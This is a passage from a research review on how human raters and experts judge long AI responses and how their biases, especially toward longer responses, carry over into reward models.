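The interface may also have changed how people read. In a pilot study, 20 of 68 participants commented on the mouse tracking. Seven comments were negative, mainly because the tracking slowed people down, and eight were positive, some because the small patch of visible text helped people concentrate. Raters may have skipped more than usual because of the extra effort, or less because they concentrated better.

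Eye tracking avoids the blurred text but requires people to come to a laboratory. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read two responses one after the other and then picked one. They could only use responses that suited their display, so this dataset doesn't cover long texts either. Having the same people read the same responses with both methods would show how much the blurring matters.

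### Scoring one response or choosing between two

The side-by-side format may cause some of the skipping, since a rater who only has to pick a winner can stop reading the worse response once the other is clearly better. Having to score each response separately gives raters more reason to keep reading.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared labels for responses shown singly and in pairs, but didn't track what raters read. They gave 33 graduate students an hour of training and used 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. Each student scored 80 responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, saw the same responses in pairs and either chose one or marked no preference. Two students labelled each item.

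Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choosing between two responses is more reliable than scoring each one separately, although developers often assume it is. Students agreed with each other on 59% of pairs when they chose directly, and on 54% when the researchers derived preferences from their separate scores. The weighted kappas were almost the same, at 0.40 and 0.38.

Gienapp and colleagues had found the opposite for answers from a search system, where alpha was about twice as high when workers compared answers. The student experiment is a cleaner test in one respect, because the same people judged the same texts in both formats. The search study used crowdworkers without this training, who may have benefited more from having a second answer for comparison.

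The format also affected which response won. The same student had the same preference in both formats for only 60% of pairs. They reversed their preference for 12%, and for the other 28% they had a preference in one format and a tie in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things.

But ordinary inconsistency could explain much of this. In the small study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choice only 68% of the time, even though the format hadn't changed. To find out how much the format added, Dsouza and Kovatchev would have needed students to do the same task twice.

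### Left and right, first and second

Neither study found a bias towards one position. De Langis and colleagues shuffled which response appeared on the left, and raters showed no significant preference for either side. In the student experiment, the first response won 43% of the time and the second 37%, probably because the first responses were slightly better. When students scored the responses separately, 23% of those shown first got the top score, compared with 16% of those shown second.

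These results apply to responses that a rater can read in about a minute. After reading 2,000 words of one report, a tired rater might skim the next one. Shuffling the order of the reports would stop this skimming from favouring one model overall, but individual labels would still be less reliable.

The order of the questions can also affect ratings. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers give responses an overall score and another group check the responses for specific errors before giving an overall score. The second group's overall scores were more closely related to the errors. Asking about errors first may help if the developer has listed the right ones, but it could also make raters pay less attention to anything not on the list.

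### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the responses, and the three researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each group found a factual error:

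| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages seem to come from about 50 to 60 responses for each tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers is much too large to be chance. However, the researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledged that their labels weren't strictly unbiased.

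The cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims, which probably explains some of the drop in real errors but can't explain why crowdworkers reported more errors in them. Workers may have treated hesitant wording as a sign that the content was wrong.

Workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay suggests they didn't check many. They got £0.60 per pair and typically earned over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair, reading two responses and looking for seven kinds of error in each.

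First impressions may also have influenced the ratings. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers marked these responses as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though the mismatch didn't make their facts any less accurate. If raters form an opinion early and judge the details to fit it, a confident opening could lead them to overlook an error several paragraphs later.

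The models in this experiment are long out of date, and current ones make fewer obvious mistakes. With fewer mistakes to compare, raters could rely more on tone. Reward models can also learn such habits from raters, including a preference for longer responses.

### Headings and bullet points

People seem to disagree about formatting more than they share a preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a small test with 30 pairs of texts that had the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold type. Two people judged each pair, and 57% of their 60 verdicts favoured markdown, which isn't distinguishable from an even split. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

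Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs favoured markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the human raters did. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human figure. Researchers who replace human raters with language models could therefore introduce a formatting bias that people don't share.

The human result fits *Diverging Preferences*, in which format was a common source of disagreement. But the human result measures only what people like. Headings could help a rater find the important part of a long report, or encourage them to read the headings and little else. Testing this would require showing raters long responses with known errors, with and without headings.

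### Splitting responses into claims

Some researchers have redesigned the rating page to make long responses easier to compare. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 break each response into short claims. Their interface lists the claims from both responses side by side, draws links between similar ones, and uses lighter grey for claims that seem less relevant to the question. Raters can still see the original text.

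The researchers tested the interface with 160 Prolific workers, each of whom judged five pairs with it and five with an ordinary page. Workers matched the dataset's labels 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% without it, a statistically significant difference. They took an average of 18 seconds longer with the new interface. Among the 138 workers who weren't always fully certain, the improvement was 6.4 percentage points.

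Shi and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but the "correct" answers were labels from the Anthropic dataset that PreferRead also uses. De Langis and colleagues say each label came from one person. The new interface may have helped workers notice what mattered, or it may have led them to match one earlier crowdworker's choice for some other reason.

The experiment also used only ten pairs. If the interface raised the match on just one of them from 25% to 75%, that alone would raise the average by five points. A larger set would show whether the interface helps in general.

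The grey shading is risky for long responses because raters use it to decide what to skip, but a program chooses what to fade. The program might fade a warning about a drug interaction, for example, because the warning looks irrelevant to a question about headaches. Shi and colleagues also say the design doesn't suit judgments of coherence, tone or style.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes a different approach, in which raters highlight the passages they like and dislike in both responses and give reasons before choosing one. This leaves a record of what they noticed. If the final page is unmarked, though, the rater may have read it and found nothing worth marking, or may never have reached it.

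### Help from an AI fact-checker

Better layout doesn't help a rater who can't tell whether a claim is true. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI assistant could help raters check claims. Prolific workers judged the accuracy of single sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. The sentences came from a set of 1,918 that the researchers' more reliable raters had already labelled.

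Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time without help, and the majority vote of several workers was right 80.6% of the time. The AI fact-checker, which searched the web for evidence, was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' labels for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

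The researchers then gave workers different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Workers relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation or confidence. This is especially harmful on sentences where the AI is less accurate than they are, since a worker who always copied it would drop from about 71% accuracy to about 61%. Showing only the search results and quotations worked better, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. If the whole gain came from the same 280 sentences, accuracy on them must have risen to about 85%.

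As workers got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more directive kinds of help made them less accurate. A developer who introduces such a tool would therefore need to keep testing whether raters still do better with it.

These workers checked one sentence at a time rather than choosing between long responses. Two 1,000-word answers could easily contain 50 sentences worth checking, and showing search results for all of them would add to the text that raters already skip. The fact-checker could select the few sentences that most need a person's attention, but only if it were good at identifying which of its verdicts might be wrong.

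## Research reports and other professional documents judged by experts

Experts often reach different verdicts on the same multi-page research report or legal memo, even when they have plenty of time and the complete document. Many of the studies so far treat expert labels as the standard that crowdworkers should meet, which makes sense if experts usually agree.

### Experts comparing answers of a few paragraphs

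An early test used much shorter texts. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, each with at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from Reddit, picked the better answer in each pair and wrote a paragraph explaining why. Some pairs contained an answer by a 2022 version of GPT-3 and a popular human answer, and others contained two human answers. The experts made 260 judgments on 140 pairs and took 15 to 30 minutes per question.

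Four fields had more than one expert, and Fleiss' kappa in those fields was 0.40 for economics, 0.50 for physics, 0.52 for biology and 0.65 for history. Overall, two experts picked the same answer about 80% of the time. Crowdworkers in WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on answering questions with web sources, agreed 73% of the time, but they judged different questions, so the seven-point gap doesn't measure the value of expertise.

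History had the longest answers and the highest agreement. The historians preferred the human answer to the model's about 76% of the time, so agreement may have been high because many pairs had an obvious winner, and probably not because long answers were easier to judge.

The WebGPT project asked crowdworkers about overall quality, factual accuracy and coherence, but not about completeness or ease of understanding, both of which turned out to matter to experts. Xu and colleagues analysed 50 written explanations from experts and 50 from crowdworkers. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided the choice in 12 expert explanations and 6 crowdworker ones. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups. Crowdworkers were more likely to cite conciseness and specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject.

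The experts' explanations were about three times as long as the crowdworkers', partly because WebGPT made explanations optional. Longer explanations leave more room to mention any quality, so the counts probably exaggerate how much more often experts mentioned accuracy and completeness. But length can't explain why crowdworkers mentioned conciseness more often.

Experts also tended to favor length, preferring the longer answer 68% of the time, compared with 52% to 57% for WebGPT's crowdworkers. They may legitimately have valued completeness. In one pair about why men go bald on top, the expert preferred an answer that gave a hormonal cause and an environmental one over an answer that gave a single theory. But the environmental cause was sun exposure, which isn't an established cause of ordinary baldness, so the detail that made the answer more complete may have been a mistake.

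### Ranking research reports three at a time

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied much longer texts. They wanted to know whether expert preferences are a good way to check ScholarQA-CS2, an automatic benchmark for systems that search the scientific literature and write a report with citations. In the benchmark, a language model acts as the judge and scores each report on four qualities:

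- coverage, the share of necessary points that the report includes
- relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation recall, the share of claims that the cited sources fully support
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to

The overall score is the average of the four.

The researchers hired five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science, the subject of the questions, and the fifth in mathematics. For each of 200 questions, an expert read reports by three of the six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes, whereas the crowdworkers who compared answers from a search system had spent 100 seconds per pair.

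Two experts ranked every set of three reports. Each ranking contains three pairs, which gives 600 pairs in total. The experts received the complete reports in a common format and were told to read each one before ranking them. Limited access to the text therefore can't explain their disagreements, although nobody recorded how much they read.

The experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs, if a pair counts as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other chose a winner. Hwang and colleagues say in a footnote that agreement rises to 82.9% if those cases get half credit.

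The 82.9% figure can't be right as described. Even if one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner on all of the remaining 45% of pairs, half credit would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. Full credit for those pairs does fit 82.9%, in which case they made up 27.9% of the total and the experts picked opposite winners on 17.1%. Half credit would then give about 69%. Leaving out the pairs where only one expert called a tie could also produce 82.9%, with opposite winners on about 11% of all pairs. On either reading, the experts picked opposite winners on fewer than one pair in five, and most of their disagreements were about whether one report was better at all.

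Agreement also depended on which systems the researchers included:

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between experts and the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three of clearly different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The same five people, with the same instructions, look much more reliable in the last row than in the first. They agreed with the judge more often than with each other, which can easily happen. If the judge always picked the better system and each expert independently picked the other one time in six, each expert would agree with the judge about 83% of the time, but two experts would agree with each other only about 72% of the time.

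Developers sometimes collect close pairs on purpose. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts with at least a master's degree compare pairs of research reports on more than 5,000 questions, with at least three experts per pair. They kept only the two best reports for each question, because a pair with an obvious winner is less useful for training. They used the majority's choice as the label. If the pattern in the table holds, experts will often disagree about such close pairs. So a crowdworker who disagrees with one expert about a whole report hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because another expert might well have disagreed with that expert too.

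### Good enough for systems, poor for single reports

Hwang and colleagues ranked the six systems by the experts' preferences and by the benchmark's scores, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.40. For individual reports, tau between preferences and scores was only 0.25. As with professional translators, averaging over many texts cancels out a lot of individual disagreement.

Much of the mismatch between the rankings came from one system, Elicit, which the benchmark placed second and the experts fifth. Without Elicit, tau rises to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where both experts agreed. Hwang and colleagues suspect their own reformatting was partly responsible, since it may have made Elicit's reports look different from what its designers intended. If so, a change in presentation lowered a system's rank even among careful expert readers.

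The 0.70 correlation needs some caution because the researchers excluded Elicit after seeing that it lowered the agreement. Six systems are also very few for a rank correlation. The published rankings give a tau of 0.47 for all six, slightly higher than the figure reported for them, and a random ordering would produce a tau at least that high about 14% of the time.

The experts' overall preferences were an even worse check on the judge's scores for particular qualities. The judge's relevance scores matched those preferences on 34.5% of pairs, about what guessing would give with three possible outcomes. This doesn't show that the judge is bad at recognising irrelevant paragraphs, because an expert may agree that a report includes irrelevant material and still prefer it for its citations.

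### Separate ratings from people who know the subject better

The researchers had experts rate each quality separately before ranking the reports. The experts marked irrelevant paragraphs, rated coverage on a five-point scale, and checked five to eight central claims against the cited evidence. This took 90 minutes per set of three reports.

They did this in two arrangements. In the "near-expert" arrangement, the four computer scientists each judged reports on five benchmark questions in or near their own field. In the "deep-expert" arrangement, each of the five experts wrote five new questions about a topic they knew intimately, usually from their own research, and judged the resulting reports. The table shows how often the experts and the judge picked the same winner or both called a tie.

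| Expert label and judge's score | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference and overall score | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Average of separate ratings and overall score | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |

The near-experts agreed with the judge about a specific quality much more often when they rated that quality directly. The judge's coverage scores matched their coverage ratings on 58.3% of pairs, but matched their overall preferences on only 25.0%. Using separate ratings hardly changed agreement on the overall verdict. The average of the separate ratings matched the judge's overall score on 66.7% of pairs, compared with 65.0% for the near-experts' overall preferences.

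Deep experts agreed with the judge on the overall verdict less often than people who knew the topic less well. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can assess a report roughly as a general researcher would, but not as a specialist would. This is plausible given how the benchmark measures coverage. A language model compiles the list of necessary points by pooling points from the reports, so the list will probably lack anything that every system missed. Someone who has published on the topic might notice that all three reports omit a crucial paper, and their label would then be better informed but agree less with the judge.

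The evidence for this is thin. The near-expert figures come from 60 pairs and the deep-expert figures from 75, and the pairs aren't independent because each set of three comes from a single ranking. The gap between 65.0% and 57.3% and the rise in agreement on relevance could both easily be due to chance. Besides the change in expertise, the questions were new, the mathematician joined, and a system called Falcon replaced Elicit, which the researchers could no longer access, though losing Elicit should, if anything, have raised agreement.

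Only one person judged each set in these arrangements, so the study can't show whether deep experts agree more with one another. *ReviewScore* (2025) hints that they might. Its annotators assessed points from peer reviews of research papers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.489, and most of the disagreements came from annotators whose own research was far from the paper's topic. Specialist knowledge could therefore make people agree more with one another but less with a language model.

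Hwang and colleagues also revisited 151 passages where an expert and the judge had disagreed about relevance. Each expert reread the passage, saw the judge's reasoning where it was available, and could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to switch, and deep experts were more likely to say both views were reasonable.

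Experts may have made some of the switches out of deference. In the Google DeepMind study of AI fact-checking, workers relied too much on the AI's explanations, and experts working outside their speciality could do the same. Other switches may have corrected something the expert had misread in a long report. In either case, the experts held few of their original labels firmly.

The experts also prioritized different qualities. One expert's rankings most closely followed that expert's own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. Two such experts could agree about every fault in a pair of reports and still disagree about which report is better.

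### Lawyers judging outputs with a built-in order

None of these studies had an independent way to tell which report was better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to create one by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write responses at three intended levels of quality. The 30 legal tasks, which included revising a clause in a client's favour and listing objections to a subpoena, came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The instructions for each response listed six qualities, such as analytical depth, precision and completeness, and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 responses to each task at each level.

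The 51 annotators were practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American law firms and took part without extra pay, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. For each task, a lawyer received three responses, one from each level, and either chose the better response in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed, or scored each response with a rubric. Legal experts wrote each rubric as a list of specific points for which a response gained or lost marks.

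| | Overall preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Higher-quality response came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Equal scores count as half a win in the rubric's 54.2%, so random guessing would give 50% in both columns. The rank correlation is Spearman's, which, like Kendall's tau, is 1 when two rankings match exactly.

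The correlation of 0.908 and the 66.9% figure describe the same preferences, though the correlation looks far more impressive. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each had a 67% chance of choosing the higher level and they chose independently, the majority would choose it about 93% of the time. Pooling therefore recovers the intended order well, even though a single lawyer's label goes against it a third of the time.

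The intended order isn't certain to be correct either. A model told to write an "intermediate" memo may still produce a good one. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, but when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 compared neighbouring levels, it preferred the higher one only 69 and 67 times out of 100. The researchers had chosen subtle differences so that the comparisons wouldn't be too easy. Some of the lawyers who disagreed with the intended order may have been right about the responses they judged.

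When two lawyers compared the same levels on the same task, they chose the same level 55.3% of the time. They usually saw different versions of the responses, so this isn't ordinary inter-annotator agreement. If each lawyer had independently picked the higher level 66.9% of the time, they would have agreed at nearly the same rate (0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7%). There is therefore little sign that the lawyers agreed about particular tasks beyond a general preference for the higher level.

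### How much of the preference was for length

The higher-quality response was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer response, regardless of content, would have recovered the intended order in nearly all of them. "Excellent" responses were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones.

Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they reversed the lengths. They kept the excellent response and had the model rewrite the good response to be longer than the excellent one by the same margin as it had been shorter. For instance, if the excellent response had 2,000 words and the good one 1,400, the new good one would have about 2,600. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs and preferred the excellent response 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

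The researchers used a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference was connected with length. Let L be the boost that the excellent response gets from being longer, and Q the boost it gets from everything else:

share preferring excellent, before = 0.5 + Q + L

share preferring excellent, after = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L = (0.703 − 0.437) / 2, or 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. The original advantage over a coin flip was 20.3 points, so length accounts for about 66% of it. Under this model, the excellent response would have won 57% of the time if the two had been equally long.

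The estimate is based on only 12 people and is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 94% for the share associated with length. The statistical model also assumes that being longer helps a response exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that lengthening the weaker response changed nothing else. The second assumption is doubtful because a language model writing 1,200 more words might add padding, but it might also cover an exception that the short version left out.

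Yang and colleagues say that the 66% isn't necessarily length bias. The quality of legal work often depends on rare exceptions and careful qualifications, which take space. If the longer version of a weaker memo was more thorough, the lawyers were right to change their minds. A panel could settle this by checking what the additional words contained, or by comparing the excellent responses with versions that had only been padded.

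Some evidence suggests that lawyers used length as a shortcut. Based on the published length figures, the three responses for a typical task probably totaled roughly 4,500 words. Three comparisons at the median speed take just under six minutes, so a lawyer who read everything in that time would have read almost 800 words a minute, about three times a normal pace. This estimate is rough, because a lawyer's first comparison on a task probably took longest and some lawyers were much slower than the median, but it suggests that many of them skimmed.

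The lawyers could also have missed problems in the source documents, because their instructions allowed them to skim or search any that were over 100 pages long. The model that wrote the responses was given only the ten passages most similar to the task. If a decisive clause was outside those passages, every response could miss it, and the lawyer might never find out.

Experience didn't help the lawyers recover the intended order. Those with four to seven years in practice picked the higher level 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, may disagree with the model's idea of an excellent memo, or may have read less carefully. The gap may also reflect a few individuals, since there were only seven senior lawyers. It resembles the result for deep experts on research reports, whose verdicts were also further from the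 researchers' standard.

### Choosing between an overall preference and separate ratings

*JudgmentBench* favours overall preferences and Hwang and colleagues argue for separate ratings, but both studies support using preferences to rank systems if there are many judgments to average. Hwang and colleagues recommend separate ratings for a different purpose, checking whether an automatic score measures the quality it is supposed to measure.

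Rubrics may also have done poorly because they correctly gave no credit for padding. When Yang and colleagues compared responses from different levels on a single rubric point, both received the same mark about three-quarters of the time. Suppose two memos each list the four objections that the rubric requires, but one explains them at twice the length. The rubric gives them equal marks, and most lawyers prefer the longer memo. The lawyers are right if the extra explanation is useful and wrong if it is padding. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because ordering the responses by length gives almost the same result as the intended order.

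Rubrics also take about two and a half times as long per judgment. But a preference label doesn't show the person who commissioned the memo which objection is missing. Finding that out requires specific questions, and experts sometimes agree much more on those. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing individual criticisms from reviews of 82 research papers. When two scientists assessed the same criticism, they agreed almost perfectly on whether it was correct and whether it had enough evidence, but only moderately on how significant it was.

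"Almost perfect" describes agreement measured by Gwet's AC1, a statistic that can stay high when nearly every item gets the same label. AC1 was far from Cohen's kappa on the same data. Part of the agreement may therefore come from most criticisms being correct, much as physicians agreed about individual sentences in medical answers when nearly all the sentences were accurate. Significance also had three levels instead of two, which gives people more ways to disagree.

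*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) shows a similar difference. Experts appraised research papers on whether microbes cause cancer. They disagreed completely on 7.7% of multiple-choice items and 19.8% of items with a rating scale. Complete disagreement was most common on the cumulative score, which required weighing several criteria together.

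A narrow question doesn't guarantee agreement, though. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts judged whether an answer stated a particular claim. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 overall, below the minimum the researchers set in advance. It was 0.75 for answers about sepsis and 0.20 for immunology, although the immunology figure is based on only 16 claims. Experts can disagree about whether a hedged or partial statement counts as stating the claim, and clearer instructions might help more than further expertise.

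For *ReportLogic* (2026), expert annotators compared two long reports on one aspect of their logic at a time and then gave an overall preference. They earned about $28 for each pair of reports. If three annotators reached three different verdicts, a specialist reread both reports along with the annotators' reasons and chose the final label. If the researchers publish only that label, people who train models on the dataset can't tell that the annotators disagreed.

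## Reward models trained on crowd preferences for long responses

When raters see only part of a long response, a reward model can still learn the right preference from enough labels, provided the raters' mistakes are random. But if most raters miss the same fault, collecting more labels reinforces the error.

### How a reward model learns from a label

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts the scores of two responses, A and B, into the probability that a rater picks A:

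P(rater picks A) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the reward model's score for response A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the two responses have equal scores, the probability is 50%. It rises to 88% if A scores 2 points higher and falls to 12% if A scores 2 points lower.

For each labelled pair, the training program calculates a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the label:

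loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

"Chosen" is the response the rater picked, "rejected" is the other one, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

If 80% of raters pick A over B, the average loss is smallest when A's score is higher than B's by the log-odds, log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. The reward model therefore learns to reproduce the proportions in the labels, whatever caused them.

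### Random mistakes

If misclicks and haste reverse 20% of the labels at random, A keeps 80% of the labels that favoured it and gains 20% of those that favoured B. Its share falls from 80% to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.75. The preference is weaker, but A still gets the higher score.

Random flips can't reverse a preference unless they affect more than half of the labels, but they do make it harder to detect. A's lead over an even split falls from 30 percentage points to 18, so a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels (30/18, squared) to establish the preference with the same confidence.

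Flips also shrink strong preferences more than mild ones. If 99% of careful raters would reject a response because it recommends a dangerous dose, the log-odds should be 4.6. With 20% of labels flipped, they fall to 1.35, and even a unanimous preference would reach only 1.39. The reward model would then penalise the dangerous response only a little more than a clumsy one.

### Blind spots that raters share

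An invented example shows why shared mistakes are worse. A ten-paragraph response contains one decisive error, and the alternative has none. Each rater reads three randomly chosen paragraphs of the flawed response, so has a 30% chance of seeing the error. A rater who sees it chooses correctly 95% of the time, and one who doesn't guesses at random. A single rater is right 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 63.5% of the time.

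Taking the majority of five raters hardly helps if they all see the same three paragraphs. Those paragraphs include the error 30% of the time, and the majority is then almost always right. The other 70% of the time, all five raters are guessing at random. Overall, the majority is right 65% of the time, and adding more raters would not improve on that. If each rater sees a separate random selection of paragraphs, a majority of five is right 74% of the time and a majority of 25 about 92%.

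Raters who miss the error may not choose at random, though. Suppose the flawed response is the more polished one, and raters who miss the error pick it 70% of the time:

| Who decides | Correct if raters who miss the error flip a coin | Correct if they pick the polished response 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 63.5% | 49.5% |
| Majority of five, same paragraphs | 65% | 41% |
| Majority of five, separate selections | 74% | 49% |

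With the polished response, a majority vote of five raters who see the same paragraphs is less accurate than a single rater. A reward model trained on every individual label would learn almost no preference, but one trained only on the majority's choices would learn to score the flawed response about 0.35 higher, because voting turns a near-tie into a clear preference for it.

The percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured these probabilities for ordinary long responses. Even when raters are shown the whole response, they can miss the same problems if most of them skip the ending.

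### Labels from annotators who could check the facts

If raters make shared mistakes because they lack information, giving them that information should produce a better reward model. The company Skywork AI tested this while building a set of open reward models, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

The same annotators labelled three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. For the second, they also saw notes written by a language model on the type of task, what the user probably wanted and how to judge that particular pair. For the third, they followed a strict checking procedure that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could also consult other AI tools, as long as they made the final decision themselves.

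The researchers trained a reward model with each set of labels and averaged its scores on general benchmarks:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, the researchers trained reward models on the three sets, and the models' scores differed by at most 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be noise, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to come from differences between the sets. Ordinary preference labelling resembles the first condition, which added almost nothing.

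The same people did the annotation throughout, so the improvement didn't come from hiring experts. Some of it may have come from the AI tools' own judgments, but in a related test, filtering the preference data with language models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human filtering.

More data didn't make up for poor labels. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the training data produced a model no better than the starting one. Liu and colleagues also took pairs that had failed their checks and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Adding swapped pairs to the 26 million that had passed raised their best model's average score across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

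If the rejected labels had been random, swapping them wouldn't have helped, because they would still have been random. The improvement suggests that the original labels were wrong more than half the time, as they would be if the labellers shared a bias. Language models probably labelled most of these pairs, so the result provides little evidence about crowdworkers' biases.

### Human labels compared with GPT-4o's

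For *CHEEMS*, a project on Chinese reward models, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on 37,618 comparisons by people and another on 332,370 comparisons by GPT-4o. The model trained on human labels did better, despite having about a ninth as much data. It chose the right response 85% of the time on prompts from public datasets, compared with 78% for the other model, and 82% compared with 74% on requests from real users.

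The same group of annotators labeled the test using the same procedure, which gives the human-trained model an advantage. But that model also scored higher on RewardBench, an English benchmark from another team, with 89.7% against 82.2%.

The 29 annotators were professionals with bachelor's degrees who worked under better conditions than most crowdworkers. They could look up facts and completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or about 12 minutes each. The result therefore supports careful human labelling, but doesn't show that hurried crowdworkers would beat GPT-4o.

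### How a slight preference for length grows

Judging by length is the best-documented habit that raters share. They can easily see which response is longer, even if they miss an error in the eighth paragraph.

The main early study, *A Long Way to Go* by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), trained reward models on three datasets, then used those models to train language models with about 7 billion parameters. People labelled the answers in WebGPT, user votes determined the labels in Stack Exchange, and a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies for RLCD.

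| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The researchers calculated the last row by grouping responses by length into bands 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so training had increased the reward almost entirely by making answers longer.

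WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most pairs and gave the two responses nearly equal scores. When a model gave them very different scores, it usually favoured the longer response, including in most of its confident mistakes. This would be expected if raters often disagreed about the content of difficult pairs but consistently leaned towards the longer response. Their disagreements about content would then cancel out in the labels, leaving length as the clearest pattern to learn.

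The researchers also replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded responses close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. The judges were language models, which may have had their own length bias. But picking the longest of eight responses won only 48% of the time, so training towards a target length must have improved the answers in some way besides making them longer.

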